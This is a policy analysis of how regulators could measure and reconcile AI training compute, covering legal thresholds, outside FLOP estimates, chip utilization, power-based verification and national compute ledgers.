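California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety documents, but these don't have to state the number of operations, so they need not give regulators any figures to add up.

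Even a precise total would combine very different kinds of training. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, training an early OpenAI reasoning model to reason probably took less than 10 per cent as many operations as GPT-4o's pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text). Yet the reasoning training improved the model far more per operation. Inventories similarly list fuel and process emissions separately because the two respond to different changes in a factory.

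A developer's total also isn't tied to a site or a period. If a company trains a model from October to March in three data centers in two countries, it reports a single number under the AI Act. That number excludes the operations the company uses to answer customers and to run most of its experiments.

Some companies have begun to disclose more than the law requires. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company allocates its compute and says it will let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose regular disclosures based on a log of every job a company runs, including each job's user, chip type, chip-hours and model.

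Dean and Larsen's example disclosure gives percentages, with 66 per cent of compute going to research on more capable models. Percentages can't be added to a national total, because a company that doubled its chips and divided them as before would publish the same disclosure. A regulator would need the chip-hours, which the log behind the disclosure would contain. Dean and Larsen also concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating. They think further auditing could keep the error at about 6 per cent.

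OpenAI and Anthropic have also published their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss can't replace a count of operations because it doesn't reflect any later training. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

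### Countries

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has developed a way to measure AI compute by country. Its 2025 method counts cloud "regions", the places where large cloud companies sell computing from a group of data centers, and records which AI chips each region offers. Cloud companies advertise this information, so anyone can repeat the count. But a region with 1,000 AI chips counts as much as one with 100,000, and the count leaves out clusters that companies keep for their own use.

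Epoch AI starts from sales, and its *Our latest work* includes an estimate for Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. By that estimate, shipments grew by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their combined speed doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, the H100 being a 2022 Nvidia chip that is the usual unit of comparison. The average TPU shipped therefore rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents, so counting only chips would have understated the growth in computing power.

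Estimates of this kind resemble the reference approach for fuel, which also begins with supply. But a chip can run for years, unlike gas, which a power station burns only once. A national compute total for 2026 would therefore need to count the chips the country received in earlier years, subtract those that owners have scrapped or sent abroad, and include the hours each remaining chip worked. Shipment figures cover only the chips a manufacturer supplied in a quarter. They may identify the buyer, but a buyer such as Google can install its chips in many countries.

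A 2025 dataset by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere gives the locations of about 500 AI supercomputers, with 75 per cent of their combined performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The researchers estimated that the dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, so the national shares depend heavily on which owners disclose their systems.

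Those shares give the United States an advantage of five to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine to one. Both ratios could be right, since they are a year and a half apart and construction was fast in between. However, if Chinese owners disclose less than American ones, the true ratio in 2025 was below five to one. A government negotiating a limit on compute would want to know which explanation is right, but it can't tell from the published figures.

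Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If so, complete declarations from all of them would cover less than 50 per cent of the worldwide total, whereas the ETS covered 85 per cent of the relevant emissions in its first year. Coverage would probably be higher in the United States, where most of these companies do their work.

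### Outside estimates and Anthropic's own figures

Outsiders also estimate the number of operations used to train individual models. Epoch AI uses the developer's published number if there is one. Otherwise it prefers to calculate the number from the model's design and training data, because estimates based on hardware usually need more assumptions. The leading companies keep all of this information secret, so people who study their models often rely on indirect evidence, such as the price of using them.

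In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were ahead of every earlier model. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that these totals include the later stages of training and quotes Anthropic as saying that many models used "considerably less".

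Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, revised his figures in that discussion. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. His old and new assumptions are below, with the number of operations calculated from each using the rule of thumb. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
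| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Operations | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

Neither change is extreme, but together they cut the operations to a quarter. The model is about a third smaller and gets half as much text per parameter, so its total number of tokens falls by more than half. Nesov also lowered the utilization he assumed for serving customers, from 60–70 per cent to perhaps 40, to keep the result consistent with Anthropic's likely profit margins. Before Anthropic's statement, the public evidence fitted either set of assumptions about equally well.

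After the writer Ethan Mollick described Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a 10²⁶ FLOP model, Anthropic told him in 2025 that it was not, and that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the correction on his blog.

This is the best test of outside estimates so far, but it is imprecise. Anthropic gave only a ceiling for most of its models and did not say which ones, so nobody can calculate an average error. Nesov points out that its largest models may well have exceeded 10²⁶. No auditor has confirmed the statement. A company might want regulators to believe that its models fall below California's threshold, though Anthropic seems to have had little to gain from this. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been proposing since June to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, and that the change would probably cover more of Anthropic's models than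 of most competitors'. His remarks appear in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

McCandlish also thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its rivals. If so, estimates for other companies may be less inflated, and dividing every outside estimate by four would be a mistake.

An error of that size would still make an outside estimate useless for checking a declaration. If a developer truthfully declared 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations, it would seem to anyone who believed the estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ that the developer had hidden three quarters of its training compute. The two figures also fall on opposite sides of California's threshold.

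Estimates from chip sales don't share this error, because they count hardware and don't depend on assumptions about any model. If training runs were smaller than outsiders believed, the same chips must have spent more time idle or on other work. Declarations limited to training runs would then account for even less of the national total.

### The missing common fields

Suppose a developer trains a model from November 2026 to February 2027 on rented chips in Ireland and Texas, and documents 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The Irish operator reports its electricity for 2026 without naming its customers. The chip manufacturer's sales figures show only that a cloud company bought the chips the previous summer. Nobody could match these three records to one another, even though all of them are accurate.

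Matching the records would require shared fields, as with the plants listed under different names in two European databases. A regulator could keep these fields confidential, as the Commission already does with electricity figures. The table compares current records with the log that Dean and Larsen propose.

| Field | EU data-center report | Developer's figure under the AI Act | Estimate from chip sales | Log proposed by Dean and Larsen |
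|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Kilowatt-hours | Operations | Chips shipped | Chip-hours |
| Site identifier | Name and municipality | Missing | Missing | Not in the example |
| Period | Calendar year | Whole of training | Quarter of shipment | Not in the example |
| Chip type | Missing | Not expressly required | Yes | Yes |
| Operator of the site | Yes | Missing | Buyer, in some cases | Not in the example |
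| Customer using the chips | Missing | The developer itself | Missing | The company, with a user for each job |

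## Turning chip time and power readings into operations at one data center

Even if all these records shared a site name and a period, the developer's figure would be in operations and the data center's in chip-hours or kilowatt-hours, so a regulator would need to convert one into the other before comparing them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes three ways to do this as part of compute accounting. If the declared uses explain nearly all the compute a data center delivered, nobody can have run a large undeclared project on its chips.

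| Option | What the regulator measures | What the declarations explain |
|---|---|---|
| A: assume efficient use | Chip-hours | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization) |
| B: convert energy | Electricity, turned into an estimate of all operations the chips performed | Declared operations × an allowance for repeated operations |
| C: match patterns | Chip-hours | Chip-hours in which the power draw, or another physical signal, looks like the declared work |

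All three options assume someone has already checked the declared operations, for instance by rerunning samples of the work. The options are still proposals, and much of the technology they need has not been built or tested.

### Chip-hours and an assumed utilization

Option A needs the least equipment. Its formula is:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

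A hypothetical data center runs 20,000 chips for 30 days, which makes 14.4 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. The only customer, an AI developer, declares 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the regulator assumes 40 per cent utilization:

1.5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.40) ≈ 10.4 million chip-hours

The declaration therefore explains 72 per cent of the chip time. Other assumptions give very different answers.

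| Assumed utilization | Chip-hours explained | Share of chip time | Chip-hours unexplained | Operations possible in the unexplained time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13.9 million | 96% | 0.5 million | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| 40% | 10.4 million | 72% | 4.0 million | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 50% | 8.3 million | 58% | 6.1 million | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

For the same hardware and the same declaration, the size of the discrepancy depends on the assumed chip utilization. It is small enough to ignore at 30 per cent, but at 50 per cent it is large enough to include an undeclared training run above the EU's notification threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

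The declaration may also be complete. If the chips averaged 29 per cent utilization all month, they performed only the declared 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator who assumed 40 per cent would still see more than a quarter of the chip time unexplained, so an honest but inefficient operator would appear to be hiding computation.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They want the regulator to assume a high utilization, because assuming a low one would attribute more chip time to the declared work than it needed. To avoid accusing honest operators, they suggest using a rate that similar work has reached in practice and helping slow operators reach it. Between rival countries, that help would transfer technology, though Baker and colleagues think the gains involved are limited.

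Operators with low chip utilization seem to be common. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) examined 608 training jobs that a research group at the chipmaker NVIDIA ran on H100 chips. Average utilization was 25.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10.9 percentage points. A separate review of large NVIDIA clusters found an average of about 20 per cent over two weeks, well below the 35 to 50 per cent that the company considers healthy.

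If the 20,000 chips in the example had averaged 25.1 per cent utilization, an honest developer would have declared 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. That total would account for 63 per cent of the chip time if utilization were assumed to be 40 per cent, and half of it at 50 per cent. A research group that tries out many designs is probably less efficient than a company training one very large model, so 25 per cent may be too low for the runs that regulators care about most. But large jobs were not reliably efficient in the NVIDIA data, where jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35 per cent and jobs on 5,888 chips averaged 13.6 per cent.

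A small mistake can waste a lot of compute. Pedersen and colleagues describe a job on 256 chips that ran slowly because someone had left a debugging setting on. The setting added checks every time the chips exchanged data, and the chips spent most of each training step waiting. Switching it off raised utilization 2.5-fold. If the same mistake cut utilization in the example from 40 to 16 per cent for 14 of the 30 days, the month's total would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so this setting could account for the whole discrepancy.

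The regulator also has to decide what counts as a chip-hour. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring chip-hours with electricity meters on each server's power supply units. If all the chips were idle for three days during repairs, excluding those days would reduce the total to 13 million chip-hours and raise the share explained from 72 to 80 per cent. The rules would need to define idle time, since a chip that is switched on and waiting still draws power.

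### Why no standard utilization exists

An inventory compiler can look up the emission factor for natural gas and be nearly right, because the fuel's carbon content determines how much CO2 it releases. Even the two French factors for 2005 were less than 4 per cent apart. Coal varies more because its moisture and ash differ from mine to mine. But most of its heat comes from burning carbon, so the CO2 released per unit of heat stays within a fairly narrow range.

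The number of operations in a chip-hour varies with the chip's utilization, which Baker and colleagues put anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent.

One reason is that chips often have to wait for data. To generate text, a chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory for every token, and if it is serving only a few users, it does little arithmetic per fetch. Processing many requests together (a larger batch) lets each fetch serve all of them. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, measured the effect of batch size in training. On an NVIDIA A100, average utilization was 0.4 per cent with one piece of text at a time and 28.1 per cent with 128. A company serving customers may still keep batches small, for example to answer them quickly.

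Training needs more operations than inference (using a finished model) for the same amount of text, because it also requires computing how to adjust the parameters. The rule of thumb of 6 operations per parameter and token applies only to training. For inference, *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses 2 operations per parameter and token, plus a smaller term that grows with the length of the text. Without that term, a model with 200 billion parameters needs 1.2 × 10¹² operations per training token and 4 × 10¹¹ per inference token. A developer that used the training formula for inference would report about three times the actual number of operations.

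The peak rate depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. According to Pedersen and colleagues, an H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats and 1,978 trillion in an 8-bit format. Suppose the regulator in the example used a 16-bit peak, but the developer had trained in 8 bits. With the 8-bit peak and the same 40 per cent utilization, the declaration would account for only 36 per cent of the chip time.

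Utilization may change along with the peak. During one training run on 6,144 chips, NVIDIA's engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of formats to 16-bit numbers alone. The chips performed about as many operations per second as before, but utilization rose because the 16-bit peak was lower. A regulator who multiplied one format's utilization by another format's peak would get the wrong number of operations, even if both figures were accurate.

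Utilization leaves out repeated operations, even though the chips use time and electricity to perform them. If the software recalculates everything it can, each training step takes roughly four units of computation instead of three. For one NVIDIA job, reported utilization was 26 per cent without the repeated operations and 33 per cent with them.

Developers can also miscount operations. One model that routes text through specialised sub-networks, trained on 288 chips, had a reported utilization of 54 per cent. The counting software had overstated the size of those sub-networks, and the corrected figure was 18 per cent. Pedersen and colleagues found two counting errors, which affected 82 of the 608 jobs. The sub-network error inflated the count about threefold, far more than the 30 per cent margin that the European Commission allows. If the developer in the example had made the same mistake,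 the true total would be about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40 per cent utilization, that would account for 24 per cent of the chip time.

### Measuring utilization at the chip

A regulator could avoid assuming a utilization if the chips reported one. NVIDIA's chips count how often the circuits that multiply matrices are busy, and these circuits do nearly all the arithmetic in modern AI. Pedersen and colleagues multiply that figure by the clock speed as a share of its maximum:

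utilization ≈ share of cycles in which the matrix circuits are busy × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

If the circuits are busy in 40 per cent of cycles and the clock runs at 75 per cent of its maximum, utilization is about 30 per cent. Using such readings instead of an assumed utilization improves the estimate, much as inventory compilers improve theirs by replacing a default emission factor with a plant's own laboratory result.

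The method estimated utilization accurately in controlled tests. Pedersen and colleagues ran 500 matrix multiplications of random sizes for each combination of chip and number format. The chips pad matrices to fit their circuits, which adds operations. After a correction for this, at least 95 per cent of the estimates for every combination were within 2 percentage points of the true utilization.

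Across the 608 real training jobs, the counters gave an average of 25.0 per cent and the developers' software 25.1 per cent, but the two figures for a single job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. For about one job in 15, they differed by more than 20 points. As with the 102 per cent coverage of German power stations, the overall figures matched closely because large errors cancelled out. The largest gaps that Pedersen and colleagues investigated came from mistakes in counting operations, so the counters may be more reliable than the average gap suggests.

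The counters include repeated operations, so their result isn't quite the utilization that option A requires. But they work for any model, and nobody has to calculate its operations per token. When NVIDIA began the work, only about 20 per cent of the jobs on its clusters reported utilization.

An operator can alter readings that its own software reports, so a regulator would need to secure them or compare them with an independent meter.

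### From electricity to operations

Option B starts from the electricity that the chips use. Baker and colleagues propose multiplying the power at each moment by the chips' efficiency and adding up the results over the period. With the units corrected, the calculation is:

operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

Here P(t) is the power in watts at time t, and e(t) is the efficiency in operations per joule. Baker and colleagues give the efficiency in operations per watt, but that unit doesn't yield operations. A watt is one joule per second, so power multiplied by time gives joules, and converting joules to operations requires a factor in operations per joule. They may have meant operations per second per watt, which is equivalent to operations per joule.

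The efficiency belongs inside the integral because it can change from hour to hour, for example when a site switches from training to serving customers. If it stays constant, the calculation reduces to energy times efficiency, which has the same form as an emissions estimate.

Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, provide realistic power figures for the example. They studied servers with eight H100 chips and a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts, and found that even demanding training used no more than 76 per cent of that on average. The 20,000 chips would fill 2,500 such servers. At 76 per cent of rated power, these would use about 14 gigawatt-hours in 30 days, or 5.04 × 10¹³ joules. Suppose tests on similar work had given an efficiency of 4 × 10¹¹ operations per joule:

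5.04 × 10¹³ joules × 4 × 10¹¹ operations per joule ≈ 2.02 × 10²⁵ operations

The declared 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations account for 74 per cent of this total if the chips repeated nothing. If the training software recalculated everything it could, the chips performed 2.0 × 10²⁵ operations to do the declared work, which accounts for 99 per cent. Baker and colleagues consider it most cautious to assume no repetition, but this would again make many honest developers look suspicious. A rule could instead limit repetition, but banning it would make training much less efficient. Inference mostly avoids this problem because chips normally have no reason to repeat operations.

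The efficiency is uncertain. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy per operation as one A100 multiplied matrices in 60 different ways, varying the number format, the numbers themselves and where the chip stored them. An operation took between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 25-fold range. Number format explained most of the variation. Within a single 16-bit format, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, about twofold. Knowing the format would therefore greatly narrow a regulator's estimate, but the remaining range is far wider than the range for gas.

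| Conversion factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 per terajoule of natural gas, French figures for 2005 | 54.7 tonnes | 56.7 tonnes | 1.04 |
| Energy per 16-bit operation on one A100 | 1.10 pJ | 2.19 pJ | 2.0 |
| Utilization in NVIDIA's 608 jobs, from chip counters (mean ± one standard deviation) | 17% | 33% | 2.0 |
| Energy per operation on one A100, five number formats | 0.786 pJ | 19.5 pJ | 25 |
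| Utilization across all kinds of work | Below 1% | About 90% | More than 90 |

The rows describe different kinds of range, so the ratios are only a rough guide. A regulator would rarely face the full 25-fold or 90-fold range, because a declaration would say what kind of work the chips did. Baker and colleagues expect that a regulator who knows the workload could work out the number of operations fairly precisely from power readings. Otherwise, the regulator might get a list of possible totals, one if the chips were training a certain model and another if they were serving it. The operator would then have to show the results of one of those workloads.

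Estimating utilization from power is harder than some published accuracy figures suggest. Enskat and Wiesner made almost 3,000 training runs on six types of chip and used utilization to predict power. The average error was about 10 per cent with one formula per chip type, and about 1 per cent with a separate formula for each number format and batch size. A regulator would have to do the reverse and estimate utilization from power, which makes the errors larger.

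On the A100, each percentage point of utilization added about 4.5 watts, and the average error with a single formula was 11 per cent. At around 300 watts, that error is 33 watts, equivalent to about 7 points of utilization. A regulator with only the power reading could therefore mistake a chip running at 28 per cent for one running at 21 or 35 per cent. Utilization is even harder to infer on the L4, a smaller chip designed for inference. It drew 63 watts at 0.5 per cent utilization and 70 watts at 22.3 per cent, so the regulator would have to detect a 45-fold difference in useful work from a difference of 7 watts. The L4 still had the smallest prediction error of the six chips, 3.5 per cent, because its power hardly changes.

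The 1 per cent error is more promising. On an A100 it would correspond to less than one point of utilization, provided the developer correctly declares the format and batch size. Enskat and Wiesner measured this error on the same single-chip runs they had used to fit their formulas. In a large cluster, chips also use power while they wait for data from one another.

### Cooling and other loads

A meter on a server records the combined power of its AI chips, general-purpose processors, memory, network equipment and fans. Newkirk and colleagues combined measurements from a national laboratory with benchmark results from a commercial operator to predict a server's power from its rate of operations. Their average error was 11.4 per cent, compared with 27 to 37 per cent for estimates based on rated power. In the example, using the rated power would give 18.4 gigawatt-hours instead of 14 and overstate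 the operations by almost a third.

A meter for the whole site also measures the energy used for cooling and lost in the power supply. If the site's power usage effectiveness is 1.3, it takes in 18.2 gigawatt-hours to deliver 14 to the servers. A regulator who assumed 1.2 would calculate that the servers received 15.2 gigawatt-hours and overestimate the operations by 8 per cent. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in efficiency, and EU operators already report both the site's and the servers' energy use.

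Finer measurement is more accurate but costs more. A few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center, but Baker and colleagues think that precise readings for individual chips might require changes to server design. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) shows a way to connect the two levels. It records the power of H100 chips ten times a second during training, fine-tuning and inference, then uses a model of the building to scale the readings up to a whole facility. A regulator could use such a model to predict the reading at the site's meter, though it was designed for planning power supplies.

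### Matching power patterns to declared work

Option C relies less on the amount of power than on how it changes over time. Training repeats a cycle in which the chips process some text, work out how to improve the model and update its parameters. Inference has no such updates. A regulator could record the power pattern of the declared work and count the chip-hours that match it.

Several studies show that it is easy to tell whether a chip is training a model when nobody is trying to disguise the work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second from each chip's built-in sensors, such as power, temperature and memory use, on nine models of NVIDIA chip ranging from laptop to data center hardware. With operators acting in good faith, their classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It wrongly reported training in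 3.1 per cent of the cases where the chip was not training.

That accuracy is impressive for readings that every recent NVIDIA chip can already provide, but the remaining errors add up at a large site. If a site used all 14.4 million chip-hours to serve customers and the same error rate applied, about 440,000 of them would be misclassified as training. The classifier also needs examples from suitable hardware. A classifier that learned from a single type of data center chip was still more than 90 per cent accurate on the other types, while classifiers that learned from consumer chips were often less than 50 per cent accurate on data center chips.

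In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a sensor that does not depend on the chip's software, a current probe clamped around the power cables of one H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. Parameter updates were especially easy to recognise. They tested only one chip, so the result may not hold for other hardware.

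A whole-building meter might also detect training, because thousands of chips calculate and exchange data in step, roughly once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated data. With at least two readings a second, their method detected 96 per cent or more of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute observation. A month contains 8,640 such observations, so a site that never trained a large model would still produce about 86 false alarms a month. Other equipment with a similar rhythm would add more. Nobody has yet tested the method on measurements from a real data center with many chips.

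These classifiers identify the type of work, but option C requires a match with the specific work the developer declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested such matching on one H200 running a small language model. He recorded the current while the chip generated text, read prompts or stood idle, and set an alarm for anything that looked different. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, the 20,000 chips in the example would trigger about 1.6 million false alarms a month, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

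The monitor did much worse when the recordings were incomplete. If the inspectors recorded text generation but not the idle chip, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the idle time. This error is at least obvious, and new recordings would fix it. But developers often change their models and software, and each change could require another visit.

Pattern matching would help the honest but inefficient operator more than the other two options would. If the pattern of power draw matches the declared training run, the chip-hours count as explained, whether utilization was 25 or 40 per cent. The forgotten debugging setting might still cause a mismatch, because it would change the pattern as well as the speed.

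## Making data-center, developer and national compute totals add up

A regulator who has converted one data center's chip time or power into operations still has to compare the result with figures that differ in scope. A developer's declaration may span several data centers, and a national compute total includes sites that never report. A ledger with a row for each data center and a column for each user would hold all these figures. No government or company keeps such a ledger. The one below is modeled on emissions accounting, and its figures are invented.

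Three sums should hold if every figure is right:

- Site sum: the uses of a data center add up to the compute it delivered.
- Developer sum: a developer's entries at all sites, at home and abroad, add up to its declaration.
- National sum: the compute that a country's reporting sites delivered, plus a residual, adds up to its national compute total.

The table applies the site and developer sums to three data centers and two AI developers, X and Y, in one quarter. One unit is 10²⁴ operations.

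| | X | Y | Others | Unexplained | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 40 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 60 |
| Site 2 | 10 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 30 |
| Site 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| All three sites | 50 | 35 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| Used abroad | 20 | 0 | | | |
| Declared | 70 | 35 | | | |

Site 1 delivered 60 units. X declared 40 of them, Y 15 and smaller customers 3, leaving 2 unclaimed. X used 50 units at home and 20 in a foreign data center, so it declares 70 in total.

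Someone who looked only at the totals would see that X and Y declared 105 units and that the three sites delivered 100. A gap of 5 per cent could pass for measurement error. In fact the declarations include 20 units that no domestic site delivered, and they leave out the 10 units that others used and the 5 that nobody explained:

105 − 20 + 10 + 5 = 100

If a hidden project used another 5 units at site 3, the sites would have delivered 105, and the two totals would match exactly. If X gave up its foreign data center the next quarter, declarations would fall to 85, and 15 units would seem to be missing although nothing had changed at home. The totals also don't show that unexplained compute makes up about 3 per cent of the compute at sites 1 and 2 but 20 per cent at site 3.

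X's foreign entry is the hardest to check because the domestic regulator has no row for that site. Suppose X really used 15 units abroad and 55 at home, and the extra 5 at home are the unexplained units. Its declared total of 70 would still be correct, and every domestic figure would stay the same. Only the foreign site's report could reveal that X had overstated its foreign use.

Some developers work across borders in this way. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models in data centers there and bring the models home. That compute would be counted in Malaysia's row and the Chinese developer's column, so neither country could check it alone.

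### When two companies count the same chips

Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave own most of those chips, so adding owners' totals to users' totals would count them twice. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this by counting each cluster under its operator, not its tenants. In the ledger, each owner reports a row and each user reports a column, and each operation belongs in a single cell.

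Some uses could still go in either of two columns. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' AI models and run those models in their own data centers. Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only a fifth of the revenue from the equivalent Microsoft products and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI follows each company's bookkeeping, so it includes this compute in Anthropic's total but not in OpenAI's. It estimates that including or excluding this compute could change a developer's total by 10 to 25 per cent.

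Suppose 4 of Y's 35 units come from a cloud company running Y's model for customers. If the cloud company also declares them, the "others" column rises from 10 to 14, and the unexplained compute falls from 5 units to 1. If neither company declares them because each expects the other to, the unexplained compute rises to 9. Double counting is the more dangerous mistake for a regulator because it makes the ledger look more complete.

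A rule could require the company that controls the chips to declare the work and name the model's developer. Epoch AI points out that a developer may be unable to switch compute that another company controls to research. For a limit on training, control of the chips therefore matters more than which company records the revenue.

An analyst can also count chips twice by mistake. Epoch AI estimates the chips that large companies own and puts the remainder under "Other". It had listed Oracle's Nvidia chips separately without subtracting them from "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, until it corrected the error in April 2026. After the correction, the total across owners agreed with Epoch AI's estimate of chip sales. That agreement shows that the division between owners is consistent, but it can't confirm the sales estimate, because Epoch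 AI bases its ownership figures on that estimate.

Outsiders can also roughly check a developer's column. Epoch AI made one estimate of OpenAI's compute from the electrical capacity the company disclosed and another from its reported spending on cloud computing. The two estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100-equivalents. Those for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000.

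The evidence for Anthropic is less consistent. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's electrical capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have grown mostly late in the year or used cheaper chips. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in how investors saw its rival. Even a perfect estimate of this kind would cover the whole company, so it could test X's total of 70 units but not how many of them X used at site 1.

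### Long training runs and small customers

A training run can last longer than the quarter a ledger covers. Suppose X uses 30 units at site 1, 5 at site 2 and 20 abroad on one run in one quarter, and the same amounts in the next. The run takes 110 units, or 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above California's threshold, but no cell in either quarter shows more than 30 units for the run. X's column would need a separate line for each run, with a running total and an identifier that stays the same across sites and quarters.

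X also has to declare operations in the quarter when the chips perform them. If it waited until the run was finished, it would declare 35 units too few for the domestic sites in the first quarter and 35 too many in the second. Both site sums would fail, even though X had declared every operation.

Small customers need a simpler procedure, since a regulator can't ask every university department for a quarterly declaration. Suppose each site may combine all customers that use less than 5 units there. The 3, 4 and 3 units in the "others" column could then belong to hundreds of organisations, or to a single company that used 10 units in total. That is 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model whose developer would have to notify the European Commission. To keep such a company out of the "others" column, the regulator would have to add up each customer's use at all sites before applying the threshold,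 and find out which customers have the same owner.

Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so in most countries other users would account for far more than the 10 per cent in this example.

### The national total

The three sites used 50 million chip-hours to deliver their 100 units, an average of 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour. An H100 would achieve this at 56 per cent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, or 28 per cent in 8-bit. Suppose the country has enough chips to supply 60 million chip-hours in the quarter. The IPCC's formula for partial coverage then gives a national total, with chip-hours in place of fuel:

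(60 million − 50 million) × 2 × 10¹⁸ + 100 × 10²⁴ = 120 × 10²⁴ operations

The residual is 20 units, and the national total is 120. If the chips outside the reporting sites perform half as many operations per hour, the residual is 10 units and the total is 110. If those chips never run, the residual is zero and the total is 100. The site reports are compatible with any of these totals.

Ten million chip-hours equals about 4,600 chips running all quarter. The chips could be in university clusters and small companies below the reporting threshold, or in military data centers that the rules exempt. They could be in a warehouse, waiting for a data center to open. Some may have broken down or left the country. All of them could also be in a single hidden data center.

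A hidden site of that size would be hard to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says intelligence services could probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but describes their ability to find sites with 1,000 as uncertain. Its chips could also contribute to a larger project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses 5,000 chips as an example of a cluster that could join others in a large training run.

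The national sum always balances when the regulator calculates the residual by subtraction. It tests the reported figures only if someone estimates the residual or the national total another way, for example by surveying small data centers and warehouses.

### How many chips a country has

The 60 million chip-hours depend on an estimate of the chip stock:

closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

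Suppose the country begins the quarter with 25,000 chips, makes none, imports 6,000, exports 500 and retires 700. It ends with 29,800. If the changes are spread evenly, it has 27,400 chips on average, which could supply 60 million chip-hours in a quarter of 2,190 hours. The closing stock becomes the next quarter's opening stock, so any errors in it carry over.

Production and imports are uncertain because few companies publish the number of chips they sell. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing the revenue from each chip model by its reported price. For imports, it combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. On that basis, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. This ratio of about seven to one lies between the two earlier estimates of five to one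 and nine to one.

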